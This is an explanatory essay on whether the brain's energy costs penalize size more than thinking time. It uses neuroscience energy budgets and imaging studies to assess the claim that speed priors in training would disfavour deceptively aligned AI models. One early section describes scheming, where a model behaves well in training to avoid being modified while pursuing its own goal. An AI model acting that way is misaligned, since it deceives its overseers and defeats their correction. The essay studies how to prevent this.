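# Whether brain energy costs penalize size more than runtime

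## The question and the argument behind it

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of the energy the body consumes at rest. Hard thinking adds very little to this. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the imaging and physiological evidence in *The metabolic costs of cognition* and estimated that goal-directed thought adds about 5% to the brain's continuous draw of about 17 watts. On those figures, the brain uses roughly 350 kilocalories a day, and an hour of concentration adds about 0.7 kilocalories, the energy in a fifth of a gram of sugar.

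A large brain uses a lot of energy, but an hour of hard thought adds almost nothing to that use. Hans Berger, who introduced the electrical recording of human brain activity (EEG) in 1929, wrote that mental work "adds only a small increment to the cortical work" that goes on all the time (quoted in *The restless brain*, Raichle 2015).

The contrast has since become relevant to artificial intelligence. Some AI safety researchers think that penalizing computation during training would favour honest models over deceptive ones, and they have used the brain as an example of what search under such a penalty can produce. Evolution penalizes a trait, in the sense used here, when animals with more of it leave fewer descendants, other things being equal, because of the burden it places on them. If the burden that mattered was energy use, the figures above suggest that evolution penalized having a large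 brain and hardly penalized thinking longer. The brain would then be a poor example of search under a penalty on thinking. Whether this follows depends partly on biology and partly on how one matches quantities in an artificial network to quantities in a brain.

### Neurons and their energy

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, and *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* estimates that a single neuron may fire around 350,000 times a day. When a neuron fires, it sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse, along its outgoing fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike can release chemical messengers that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire.

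The energy for this comes from adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that all cells use to power their work. The brain makes almost all of its ATP from glucose, using oxygen, and it stores so little fuel that the blood has to keep delivering both. According to the review *Synapses*, a 1.4 kg brain uses about 49 of the 250 millilitres of oxygen that a resting adult consumes each minute. The skeletal muscles use about the same share, although they make up 40% of the body.

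Part of the brain's consumption is *upkeep cost*, the energy a neuron uses even when it is silent. This covers cell maintenance (housekeeping) and the resting voltage across the cell's membrane, which the neuron needs to be able to fire when a signal arrives. The rest is *signalling cost*, the energy for firing spikes and passing signals across synapses. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* explains that most of the signalling energy goes to molecular pumps, which push charged atoms back across the membrane after a signal has let them through.

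Neurons fire even when a person is resting or asleep. *Standing activity* here means the signalling that goes on with or without a task, and *task-evoked cost* means the extra energy the brain uses when a person begins something demanding. Standing activity is computation, unlike upkeep, but the two are easily confused because both continue while a person lies idle. Much of the argument below depends on this distinction.

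### Networks, priors and deceptive models

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, and some other numbers, until the network's outputs are good. These adjustable numbers are called *parameters*. A model's *size* is its number of parameters, much as a brain's size is its number of neurons and synapses.

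A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. In a language model, each pass produces one token, which is a word or part of a word, so a long answer takes many passes. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (*FLOPs*), which are individual steps of arithmetic. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls these reasoning systems, and uses "inference-time scaling" to mean improving a system's performance by giving it more computation during use.

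Many settings of the parameters would do equally well on the same training data. Which one training arrives at depends on its *prior*, or inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some of these solutions over others. A *simplicity prior* favours solutions with a shorter description, while a *speed prior* favours those that need less computation.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey of the idea, lists four measures of "less computation". Two apply to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works one step at a time: the average number of steps it takes over its inputs, and the number it takes on the worst input. The other two apply to a circuit, a network of gates that each perform one elementary operation. *Circuit size* is the number of gates, and *circuit depth* is the length of the longest chain of gates that must work one after another. A wide, shallow circuit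 can be very large and still finish quickly, so a prior against size and a prior against depth may favour quite different solutions.

The speed prior is meant to prevent *deceptive alignment*, or scheming. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal of its own. For instance, it may predict that its developers would modify it if it behaved badly, and that waiting would serve its goal better. Its behaviour in training can look exactly like that of a model with no such goal, so researchers would like a training process that never produces a deceptively aligned model.

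### Why a cost on computation might help

The survey illustrates the reasoning with an employee. A worker who simply wants to do the task thinks about the task. A worker who does it because the boss asked may also think about how the boss will judge the result, whether good work could bring a promotion, and whether a promotion could lead to taking the boss's place. The scheming worker does more thinking for the same output. This reasoning leads to the conjecture that, where a set of tasks does not require deception, the program that reaches a given level of performance with the least computation is not deceptive. The survey warns that many of the arguments around this conjecture lack formal proof.

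In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Paul Colognese argues that a deceptive program uses computation to make its plans, check whether it is still in training and manipulate the training process, none of which improves its performance. He adds that the penalty has to fall on average computation, because a penalty on the maximum leaves a program free to scheme on easy inputs, where it has computation to spare.

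In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation scheming wastes. Suppose that a network can perform at most 10,000 steps in series on each input, and that it needs ten of them to conclude that doing well in training serves its goal. Scheming then uses about 0.1% of the available computation. A schemer's goal could also be simpler and so take fewer parameters to represent, but Carlsmith estimates that this saves at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%. He guesses that the loss in speed outweighs the gain in simplicity. He adds that a model with some form of memory might store its conclusion instead of deriving it again, and that training may not select strongly enough for differences this small to matter.

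Comparing a percentage of computation with a percentage of parameters also requires an exchange rate between the two, which Carlsmith leaves for others to estimate. Brains are an obvious place to look for one, because natural selection shaped both how much machinery they have and how hard it runs.

The survey credits Evan Hubinger, a researcher on deceptive alignment, with several reasons for optimism. One is that speed priors may be the closest match to the prior that natural selection imposed on brains, so models found under a similar prior might acquire goals closer to human ones. The survey replies that genes and culture contributed much else to human values. It thereby accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that selection favoured speed.

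### The argument in four premises

The energy figures put exactly that point in doubt. The argument runs as follows.

1. The brain spends most of its energy regardless of the task its owner is doing.
2. Selection through energy therefore falls on the amount of brain tissue and not on the time spent thinking.
3. Tissue corresponds to a model's parameters and memory, and thinking time corresponds to its runtime.
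4. So evolution is not an example of search under a cost on runtime, and the human case says little about what such a cost would do.

The measurements reported in Premise 1 are compatible with two different ways a brain might use energy. It might spend most of the energy maintaining its tissue, whatever that tissue is doing, or it might spend most of it on constant activity, which is computation that never stops. In the second case, selection could reduce energy use without removing any tissue, by favouring neurons that fire less often.

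The step from premise 1 to premise 2 also needs an extra assumption. Selection acts on differences between individuals, so an item's share of the energy budget does not determine how strongly selection acts on it. Even a small use of energy can matter if it varies between individuals and food is short. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) points out that a 5% increase in energy use, sustained over 20 days of continuous focus, adds up to a day's worth of the energy the brain uses for cognition.

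The fourth item is the conclusion, and it is stronger than the premises because it covers any kind of penalty on runtime, while premises 1 and 2 concern energy. An animal can lose more than energy by thinking for too long. If it deliberates while a predator approaches, it uses hardly any extra glucose but may die because of the delay. The conclusion follows only if such penalties were slight or differ in some relevant way from the penalty a speed prior would impose.

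### Two meanings of runtime

Then there is the word "runtime" in premise 3. The runtime of a model on a problem is the computation it spends on that problem, and this is a product:

runtime = compute per step × number of steps

*Compute per step* is the number of operations in one forward pass, or the work a brain does in one short interval. *Number of steps* is how many passes the problem takes, or how much time it takes a brain. A model that performs a trillion operations per pass and writes 1,000 tokens has the same runtime as one that performs two trillion per pass and writes 500.

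A person who thinks for longer takes more steps, and some experimental evidence supports comparing that thinking time to the number of tokens a reasoning model produces. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described the experiment in *The cost of thinking* (2025). Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, timed the people to the millisecond, and counted the tokens the models produced while working out an answer. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same pattern held across problem types, with arithmetic the least demanding for both and a set of visual puzzles the most. It is therefore reasonable to treat thinking time and token count as counterparts, but the researchers did not measure how much energy a second of thought or a token uses.

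Premise 3 separates size from runtime, but compute per step is harder to place on either side. In a brain, it depends on the number of neurons and synapses and on how active they are. An ordinary artificial network uses every parameter in every pass, so a larger network also does more computation per pass. If size and compute per step rise together, a penalty on size may also be a penalty on compute per step, which is one of the two factors of runtime. The conclusion could then hold for the number of steps but fail for compute per step.

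The distinction also matters for deceptive models. In Carlsmith's calculation, the schemer's ten steps take place inside a single forward pass of fixed length, so the extra reasoning displaces useful work without lengthening the pass. A reasoning model that schemes in its chain of thought writes additional tokens, which increases its number of steps. A penalty on the length of answers would therefore affect only the reasoning model.

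The brain's energy budget, covered next, and the measurements of effortful thought after it test premise 1. Premise 2 depends on the evidence about brain evolution, especially on whether species with larger brains have had to make trade-offs to support them. The energy used to store and change memories bears on premise 3, which counts memory as part of what tissue provides, and a closer comparison of the brain's energy use with the quantities in a network completes the test of that premise. The conclusion in item 4 raises the questions of which kind of speed prior, if any, the brain can be an example of, and whether the training of present-day models penalizes size, compute per step or number of steps.

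## What the brain spends its energy on

According to many accounts, the brain spends most of its energy keeping neurons ready to fire. Quanta Magazine attributes at least half of the brain's energy use to membrane potentials, the voltages that prime a neuron to fire. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (Larios, Sullere and Gu, 2025) attributes 70% to 80% to resting membrane potentials and the cycling of vesicles, the packets in which a synapse stores its chemical messengers. These figures would support premise 2, that energy use depends on the amount of tissue, if they described silent tissue.

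Most of the energy in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, goes to signaling rather than upkeep. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same molecular pump serves both. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (Karbowski, 2014) describes how the pump uses one molecule of ATP to push three sodium ions out of the cell and bring two potassium ions in. In a silent neuron, the pump offsets a slow leak through the membrane. In an active neuron, it also removes the sodium that each spike and each synaptic event lets in. Each job "maintains the membrane potential", but only offsetting the leak is upkeep. To separate the two, researchers have to work out how much sodium enters through the leak and how much through signaling.

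### How an energy budget is built

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated what the rodent cortex spends its energy on, and later budgets follow their method. Grey matter is the tissue that holds neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses.

They started with a single spike. A spike changes the voltage across the membrane by about 100 millivolts, and the charge this takes depends on the area of the membrane:

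charge = π × diameter × length × capacitance per unit area × change in voltage

A typical neuron in the rodent cortex has about 4 centimetres of axon, its outgoing fibre, with a diameter of 0.3 micrometres. Charging that much membrane takes at least 236 million sodium ions. The cell body and the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, bring the minimum to 288 million. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this by four because sodium and potassium currents partly cancel each other during a spike, then divided by three because the pump removes three sodium ions per ATP. This gave 384 million ATP molecules per spike.

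The spike then reaches about 8,000 release sites. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a quarter of them release a vesicle, which holds some 4,000 molecules of glutamate, the main excitatory messenger. Glutamate opens channels in the receiving neuron, and roughly 100 ions enter for every molecule released. Pumping them out takes about 137,000 ATP per vesicle. Recycling the glutamate and removing the calcium that triggered the release add far less, bringing the total to about 164,000 ATP per vesicle, or 328 million for 2,000 vesicles. Together, the spike and its synaptic effects use about 710 million ATP.

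Attwell and Laughlin calculated the leak in a silent neuron from the electrical resistance of its membrane. They estimated that offsetting the leak takes 342 million ATP molecules a second in the neuron and 102 million in its accompanying glial (support) cell. At four spikes a second, by their estimate, signaling uses more than six times as much ATP as maintaining the resting voltage. They multiplied the sum of the two by the 92 million neurons in a gram of rat cortex and got 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, as much as human leg muscle uses during a marathon.

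This total leaves out housekeeping. Attwell and Laughlin added 10 micromoles for it, based on measurements of whole brains, bringing the total to 40. Direct measurements of the rat cortex range from 33 to 50. Rebuilding tissue seems to account for little of the housekeeping. By their figures, making proteins uses about 2% of the whole brain's ATP, and the turnover of membrane lipids uses perhaps 5%.

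The distribution of mitochondria, the structures that make most of a cell's ATP, provides a separate check on the energy budget, and the two roughly agree. In the visual cortex, dendrites contain 62% of the mitochondria and account for 53% of the energy use in the budget. Axons and their endings contain 36% of the mitochondria, compared with a predicted 42% of the energy use.

### Cheaper spikes

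The factor of four came from the giant axon of the squid. During a spike, sodium flows in and raises the voltage, and potassium flows out and lowers it. If both kinds of channel are open at once, some of the sodium only offsets the escaping potassium, so the neuron has to admit more than the minimum. This overlap is large in the squid axon, but experiments found much less in mammalian neurons. In the main excitatory cells of the cortex, only 24% more sodium enters than the minimum.

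Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, put the new factor of 1.24 into the old calculation. The energy used per spike fell by 69%, and the budget without housekeeping fell from 30 to 20.4 micromoles. The share of that budget spent on spikes fell from 47% to 21%, while the share spent on the channels that glutamate opens in receiving neurons rose from 34% to 50%. The share spent on maintaining the resting voltage rose from 13% to 20%, although the amount of energy it used had not changed. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives nearly the same division from Harris and colleagues (2012), with 22% for spikes, 20% for the resting voltage and about 50% for currents in receiving neurons.

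The revision also made housekeeping harder to estimate. The revised total is 27.2 micromoles if housekeeping takes a quarter of all energy, which is below the measured range, and 40.7 if it takes half, which is well within it. Upkeep, which also includes maintaining the resting voltage, would make up 40% of the cortex's energy use in the first case and 60% in the second. The 60% figure is probably too high for the cortex, because the estimate that housekeeping takes half comes from whole brains, which include a lot of white matter. But whether upkeep or signalling uses more energy still depends mostly on housekeeping, the item researchers understand least.

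### Where upkeep does dominate

White matter connects distant parts of the brain and consists mainly of long axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation. It has few synapses, and its energy budget looks quite different from grey matter's. The table below compares the 2001 budget (with housekeeping added) and the two budgets from Howarth and colleagues with the more recent division in Jamadar and colleagues.

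| Share of energy | Cortex, 2001 | Cortex, 2012 | Cerebellar cortex, 2012 | Grey matter, 2025 | White matter, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 35% | 16% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Synapses and other signalling | 30% | 44% | 18% | 61% | 16% |
| Resting voltage | 10% | 15% | 34% | 20% | 58% |
| Housekeeping | 25% | 25% | 38% | 11% | 24% |
| Total upkeep | 35% | 40% | 72% | 31% | 82% |

(Rounding keeps the 2025 columns from adding up to exactly 100%.)

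In the 2025 figures, grey matter spends 49% of its energy on synaptic transmission, 8% on calcium activity in the sending cell and 4% on recycling messengers, which together make up the synaptic share. Signalling as a whole uses about 70% of grey matter's energy, and upkeep uses about 30%. In white matter, signalling uses about 18% and upkeep about 82%, so the common account is correct there.

It is also right about the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Most cerebellar neurons are granule cells, which are tiny, receive only about four excitatory inputs each and have very long axons to keep at their resting voltage. Howarth and colleagues estimate that, excluding housekeeping, a granule cell uses 132 million ATP a second, while a Purkinje cell, the region's large output neuron, uses 8.19 billion. There are 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell,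 so granule cells use two thirds of the region's signalling and resting energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) finds that a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses at least ten times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, even though the whole-brain average per neuron varies little between species.

White matter uses less energy per gram than grey matter, so it adds less to the total than its bulk suggests. *Synapses* puts its consumption in rats at about 40% of that of grey matter, and *Quantitative imaging of energy expenditure in human brain*, which measured ATP turnover with magnetic resonance, found a threefold difference in people. If a brain held equal weights of the two and grey matter used three times as much energy per gram, signalling would take about 57% of the total on the 2025 shares. The cerebellum would lower this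 somewhat. Standing activity and upkeep therefore seem to use similar amounts of energy across the whole brain, but standing activity clearly uses more in the regions most involved in thought.

Raichle gives a higher estimate, that glutamate signalling triggered by spikes uses 60% to 80% of the brain's energy, but warns readers to treat the basis for this estimate with caution.

Most of these calculations describe rodents. A human cortex has between a third and a tenth as many neurons per gram as a rat's but about the same density of synapses, so each neuron has more of them. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that a tenfold lower density of neurons would reduce energy use per gram by 54% and raise the share going to the channels that glutamate opens from 34% to about 74%. Measured rates in the cortex of monkeys are also 54% lower than in rats on average. The exact match is partly luck, given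 the uncertainty in the inputs, but it suggests that signalling takes at least as large a share in primates as in rodents.

### What remains when neurons fall quiet

Anaesthesia and coma provide a way to test the energy budgets without counting ions. Both reduce firing but leave the tissue in place, so signalling should use less energy while upkeep continues. If upkeep used nearly all the energy, total consumption would hardly change.

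The brain uses much less energy when its activity falls. Attwell and Laughlin cite measurements in which coma cut the whole brain's energy use by about half. Scientific American reports an experiment in which deeply anaesthetised rats produced 50% less ATP than mildly anaesthetised ones. The fall from full wakefulness would presumably have been larger, and Chen, one of the researchers, speculated that housekeeping takes about a third of the ATP in a fully awake brain. Some neurons also keep firing under anaesthesia, so the fall in energy use tends to understate how much energy ongoing activity uses.

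A second kind of experiment blocks the sodium–potassium pump. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* reports that about 45% of baseline energy use then remains, considerably more than many budgets assume. Researchers know surprisingly little about which processes account for this remainder, according to the paper. Neurons may use some of it to continuously take apart and rebuild filaments of actin, a protein in their internal skeleton.

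The two kinds of experiment are hard to reconcile in detail. Blocking the pump stops the signals and the upkeep of the resting voltage, so only housekeeping should continue. In a coma, both housekeeping and the upkeep of the resting voltage should continue, so more energy use should remain than when the pump is blocked. But about half remains in both cases. Perhaps the resting voltage takes less energy to maintain than the budgets suggest, or perhaps measurements of whole brains are too coarse to reveal the difference. The fall in coma still rules out the idea that nearly all of the brain's energy maintains silent tissue.

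The brain's energy use also changes between sleep and waking activity. Howarth and colleagues cite recordings from the part of the rat cortex that handles input from the whiskers, where neurons fired 3.8 times a second during sleep and 7.8 times a second while the animals ran through a textured environment. They expect spikes and synapses to use about half as much energy during sleep, with no change in upkeep.

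### Computation, communication and inhibition

Levy and Calvert (2021) divided the human cortex's energy use between communication and computation. They counted spikes and the release of chemical messengers as communication, and the combining of inputs within a neuron as computation. They concluded that communication uses about 35 times as much energy as computation. In *Brain power*, a commentary on this accounting, Balasubramanian (2021) discusses what such an imbalance implies for the layout of neural circuits.

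The ratio is hard to reconcile with the energy budget of Howarth and colleagues, in which the largest item is the current that flows into receiving neurons, where inputs combine. It therefore depends heavily on how one separates communication from computation and what one assumes about each synapse. The ratio also matters less here than it may seem. A brain computes by having neurons send results to one another, and both processes use more energy when neurons fire more, so the energy spent on communication should not be counted as upkeep.

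A more recent challenge to these budgets concerns inhibitory synapses, which make the receiving neuron less likely to fire. The budgets assume that these synapses use almost no energy, because the chloride ions that carry most inhibitory signals move down a much smaller electrical gradient than sodium does. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that leaving out the energy used to pump chloride would lower their total by only 3%. In *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, Menzikov, Zaichenko and colleagues (2026) propose that some inhibitory receptors split ATP themselves. They cite as evidence a site on the receptor that can split ATP, and experiments in which molecules that interfere with this splitting weakened the receptor's response. They also note that shortages of oxygen or glucose impair inhibitory neurons first.

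This is still a hypothesis, and the last observation has other possible explanations, since a cell can be sensitive to a shortage without using much energy. If the hypothesis is right, the extra energy counts as signalling, and the budgets so far have understated how much energy signalling uses.

### The cost as an equation

These items fit into a simple expression for the energy a brain uses per second:

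E = N(u + s·r) + T

N is the number of neurons, u is the energy used per second to maintain one neuron, s is the energy used by one spike and its synaptic effects, and r is the standing firing rate. T is the task-evoked energy use per second. Upkeep uses N·u per second, and standing activity uses N·s·r.

Take one gram of rat cortex and the revised figures, with housekeeping at a quarter of the total. All amounts are in ATP molecules.

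- N = 92 million neurons.
- u = 444 million per second for the resting voltage of the neuron and its glial cell, plus 744 million for housekeeping, or about 1.19 billion.
- s = 119 million for the spike plus 328 million for its synaptic effects, or 447 million.
- r = 4 spikes per second, so s·r is about 1.79 billion per second.

Each neuron uses about 2.98 billion ATP molecules a second, 40% for upkeep and 60% for standing activity. Multiplied by N, this gives 2.7 × 10¹⁷ molecules a second, equal to the 27.2 micromoles per gram per minute that Howarth and colleagues report. If T were 5% of the total, as Jamadar and colleagues estimate for goal-directed thought in people, it would add about 0.14 × 10¹⁷ molecules a second. Raising the average firing rate from 4 to about 4.3 spikes a second would use the same additional amount.

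The equation quantifies the difficulty with premise 2. With the other terms fixed, removing a tenth of the neurons saves 10% of the standing cost. Lowering the firing rate by a tenth saves 6%, or 4% if housekeeping takes half of all energy. Removing neurons saves more, but lowering the firing rate still saves a substantial amount. Natural selection could have cut this tissue's energy use by 30% either by removing 30% of its neurons or by halving their firing rate, assuming the animal could cope with either loss.

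Premise 1 holds up well, since N(u + s·r) is much larger than T in this example. But it holds partly because the cortex is always signalling, which is not the reason premise 2 requires.

The split between upkeep (u) and standing activity (s·r) depends heavily on the firing rate. The two use equal energy at about 2.7 spikes a second. Attwell and Laughlin used a rate of four, the top of the 1.5 to 4 range of averages from studies of freely moving rats, partly because laboratory rats receive little stimulation. But they also worried that recordings miss neurons that seldom fire. At 1.5 spikes a second, upkeep would take 64% of the energy in this example. The total would then be only 17 micromoles, about half the lowest measured value, so some other item in the budget would have to be much larger than estimated.

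The value of s also isn't really constant. As neurons fire faster, each synapse becomes less likely to release a vesicle, so additional spikes use less energy. s is also an average over cells that differ widely, as the cerebellum shows. The equation is good enough for comparing the main uses of energy, but not for predicting exactly how a large change in firing would affect the total.

Attwell and Laughlin also showed that a design that saves energy on maintaining resting neurons can use more on signalling. Suppose a group of neurons has to represent 100 different conditions, one at a time. With one neuron per condition, it needs 100 neurons, of which one is active. If a pair of active neurons represents each condition instead, 15 neurons are enough, because they form 105 different pairs. If each neuron uses one unit of energy to maintain its resting voltage and each active neuron uses one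 more to signal, the first scheme uses 101 units and the second 17. The second has one more active neuron but 85 fewer neurons in all.

The shared code's advantage shrinks as active neurons fire faster. In the 2001 figures, the best shared code used about a quarter as much energy as the one-neuron scheme at four spikes a second, but the one-neuron scheme used less above about 60 spikes a second. Penalizing energy use can therefore favour either a small, busy population or a large, quiet one, depending on how fast the neurons have to fire.

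## How much energy effortful thought adds

Jamadar and colleagues took their estimate that goal-directed thought adds about 5% to the brain's energy use from a single earlier review, Raichle's *Two views of brain function* (2010). Raichle wrote that the extra energy used during changes in brain activity is "often less than 5%" of the resting rate. He supported this with brain images from an experiment on how people process single words, published by Petersen and colleagues in 1988.

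Those images show blood flow in particular regions of the brain. Petersen's team made them with positron emission tomography (PET), which locates a radioactive tracer in the body. Raichle writes in the caption that regional blood flow often changes by no more than 5% of its resting level during a task. The 5% figure was therefore originally a rough ceiling on local changes in blood flow, but Jamadar and colleagues present it as a rise in glucose consumption.

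If energy use rises by 5% in regions that make up between a tenth and a fifth of the brain, the brain's total rises by only 0.5% to 1%. Raichle gave the same range in a 2006 essay, reproduced on the website Art & Organism, writing that momentary demands may add as little as that.

The 5% figure also looks better supported than it is because so many papers repeat it. The review *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, 2025) cites four papers for it. Raichle co-wrote three of them, and the fourth is an early version of the Jamadar review. Raichle's 2015 essay repeats the figure and cites a review he co-wrote in 2006. The figure could still be about right, but checking it requires measurements of the whole brain.

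### Measuring the whole brain

Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues (1955), in *The Effect of Mental Arithmetic on Cerebral Circulation and Metabolism*, made one of the earliest such measurements. Their subjects breathed a little nitrous oxide for ten minutes while the researchers sampled the blood entering and leaving the brain. The speed at which the brain absorbs the gas gives its blood flow, and from this one can work out how much oxygen it uses:

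oxygen use = blood flow × (oxygen in blood entering the brain − oxygen in blood leaving it)

Thirteen young men, all students or faculty members, first lay still and as relaxed as the procedure allowed. They then solved arithmetic problems that the researchers read aloud, starting five minutes before the second measurement and continuing until it ended. A face mask kept the men from speaking, so they held up one to five fingers to answer each problem. The researchers read the next problem as soon as they answered.

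Average oxygen use was identical in the two sessions, even though the men's pulse rose from 73 to 78 beats a minute in the second and the electrical rhythms of their brains became faster and weaker, as often happens when the brain is more active. The result is based on 11 men, because the team lost one man's blood-flow data to technical problems and excluded another who froze and could not answer even the easiest question.

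Sokoloff and colleagues considered several explanations. Thought might need no extra energy. The brain might use its energy more efficiently during arithmetic, or some regions might become less active as others became more active. The working neurons might also be such a small part of the brain that a "relatively crude method" could not detect the change.

The last explanation is plausible, because a 5% rise would have been only 0.2 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams of brain per minute. At rest, these men used 4.0 millilitres, compared with 3.3 in a separate group of rested young men, and the researchers suspected that anxiety about the coming test caused the difference. If so, anxiety had already raised oxygen use by about 20%, four times the size of that rise. The method could easily have missed the effect of arithmetic, because it had missed the difference between sleep and waking. The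 same laboratory had found no fall in the brain's oxygen use during natural sleep, whereas Raichle describes the increase on waking as "striking".

Forty years later, Madsen, Hasselbalch and colleagues used a version of the same technique in *Persistent resetting of the cerebral oxygen/glucose uptake ratio by brain activation*, but also measured glucose. Their volunteers took the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which people have to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Whole-brain oxygen use again stayed the same, but glucose use and blood flow both rose by 12%.

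The two fuels can diverge because a cell can break glucose down partway without oxygen. This yields only 2 molecules of ATP, while complete breakdown with oxygen yields 30 to 32. If the additional glucose in the card-sorting experiment went through the oxygen-free route, the gain in ATP was very small:

- For every 100 molecules of glucose at rest, complete breakdown gives about 3,100 ATP.
- The 12 additional molecules give 24 ATP.
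- The rise in energy is therefore 24 / 3,100, or about 0.8%.

This calculation assumes that the brain completely breaks down all the glucose it takes up at rest. If it doesn't, the percentage is slightly higher. The calculation also doesn't show what happened to the remains of the additional glucose. If the brain stored them or released them into the blood for other organs to use, the body lost little food. If they were wasted, the 12% is closer to the true increase in food used.

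Few other studies have covered the whole brain. The results Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka found range from an increase of about 10%, reported by Roland and colleagues in 1987, to no significant effect in two other studies. These results are consistent with a true average anywhere from zero to a few percent. About 5% is better treated as a cautious upper estimate for an ordinary task than as a measured average.

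### Local rises and offsetting falls

Individual regions change much more than the whole brain. Roland and Friberg (1985), in *Localization of cortical areas activated by thinking*, tracked radioactive xenon through 254 regions of the cortex in 11 people and found that blood flow increased when the participants were only thinking, with nothing to look at and no movements to make.

Scans of glucose uptake or blood flow can greatly overstate how much more energy a brain region uses when it is active. *Nonoxidative glucose consumption during focal physiologic neural activity* (Fox et al., 1988) reports PET measurements of both, along with oxygen use, in people viewing a checkerboard pattern. Glucose uptake in the visual cortex rose by 51% and blood flow by 50%, but oxygen use rose by only 5%. Given the ATP yields above and the paper's resting ratio of 4.1 molecules of oxygen per molecule of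 glucose, the region's ATP production would have risen by roughly 9%.

| Experiment | Area | Oxygen use | Glucose use | Blood flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic, Sokoloff and colleagues | Whole brain | No change | Not measured | No change |
| Card sorting, Madsen and colleagues | Whole brain | No change | +12% | +12% |
| Checkerboard, *Nonoxidative glucose consumption during focal physiologic neural activity* | Visual cortex | +5% | +51% | +50% |

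Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that, across the wider literature, a brain region's use of oxygen or glucose rarely changes by more than 25%, and that a cognitive task raises its total energy use by 50% at most. Some experiments with flashing lights, word games or memory tests detected a clear local rise, while others with similar tasks detected none.

These rises hardly show in the total partly because other regions become less active. Raichle describes noticing this by accident. Researchers normally subtract a scan taken at rest from one taken during a task, to see what the task switched on. When he subtracted the task scan from the resting scan instead, an area in the middle of the brain's upper rear surface appeared almost every time, whatever the task. His colleague Gordon Shulman then combined nine PET studies with 134 subjects and mapped a set of regions that become less active during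 demanding tasks. Researchers now call these regions the default mode network.

Some of these early images showed only blood flow, but later work found that, for at least some tasks, the quieter regions also use less energy. The exchange reverses when the task ends, according to Jamadar and colleagues. As an illustration, suppose that regions making up 15% of the brain's energy use increase their consumption by 20%, and that others making up another 15% reduce theirs by 10%. The whole brain then uses only 1.5% more:

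(0.15 × 20%) − (0.15 × 10%) = 1.5%

Oxygen supply may also limit how far the brain's total energy use can rise. A working muscle can take up to 95% of the oxygen in its blood, but the mammalian brain normally takes no more than 40%, and some researchers think the density of its smallest blood vessels sets this limit. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka suggest that the brain's large networks take turns being active partly to keep total activity steady. If so, energy use rises little during a task partly because the brain already runs close to its limit, and the small rise doesn't show that the computation itself takes little energy.

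Making a task harder adds even less than starting it. Jamadar and colleagues describe an experiment by Hahn and colleagues (2020) in which people played Tetris at different levels of difficulty inside a scanner. The link between glucose use and communication among brain networks changed most when people went from resting to playing the easy level, and changed only slightly further when they moved to a harder one.

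### The cost in food

A 5% increase in the brain's 17 watts is 0.85 watts, so eight hours of concentration adds about 6 kilocalories. If the true increase is 1%, the same eight hours adds a little over 1 kilocalorie, and if it is 10%, about 12.

The brain accounts for a fifth of the body's resting energy use of about 85 watts, so a 5% rise in the brain's use raises the body's by 1%. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka note that walking slowly or washing dishes about doubles the body's resting energy use. An hour of concentration therefore takes about as much additional energy as 36 seconds of slow walking.

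In whole-body measurements, reading in a chair took the same amount of energy as just sitting in one, or very slightly more. Published surveys report that reading, writing, studying and thinking raise energy use by between 0 and 50%, but they compare these activities with lying in bed, and people generally read and write sitting up. Most of the apparent increase from studying comes from holding up the body.

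When Troubat and colleagues (2008) measured chess players in a laboratory, the players did not use significantly more energy during a game than while sitting at rest. Many articles nevertheless claim that a grandmaster burns 6,000 kilocalories a day during a tournament, at least twice what an ordinary person uses. The extra 3,000 kilocalories would require about 145 watts around the clock, more than eight times what the entire brain uses. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka could not find the origin of the claim, but they suspect that someone extrapolated from players' heart rates, which can briefly climb very high. Some players do appear to lose weight at tournaments, but stress is a more likely cause than calculation.

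A rise of 1% would be hard to detect in a whole-body measurement, so the chess study cannot show whether thought adds 1% or 5% to the brain's energy consumption. But it is evidence against a large increase in energy use elsewhere in the body, which measurements of the brain alone would miss.

### Is rest a fair comparison?

All these experiments compare a task with rest, and people at rest keep thinking. Raichle assumes that volunteers lying quietly in a scanner mostly daydream. *Functional Imaging Studies*, a review in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, reports that 70% to 80% of the energy an awake, resting brain uses goes to the same kind of signalling that tasks involve. The small increase in energy use during a task may therefore measure the difference between two kinds of thinking rather than the total energy thinking takes.

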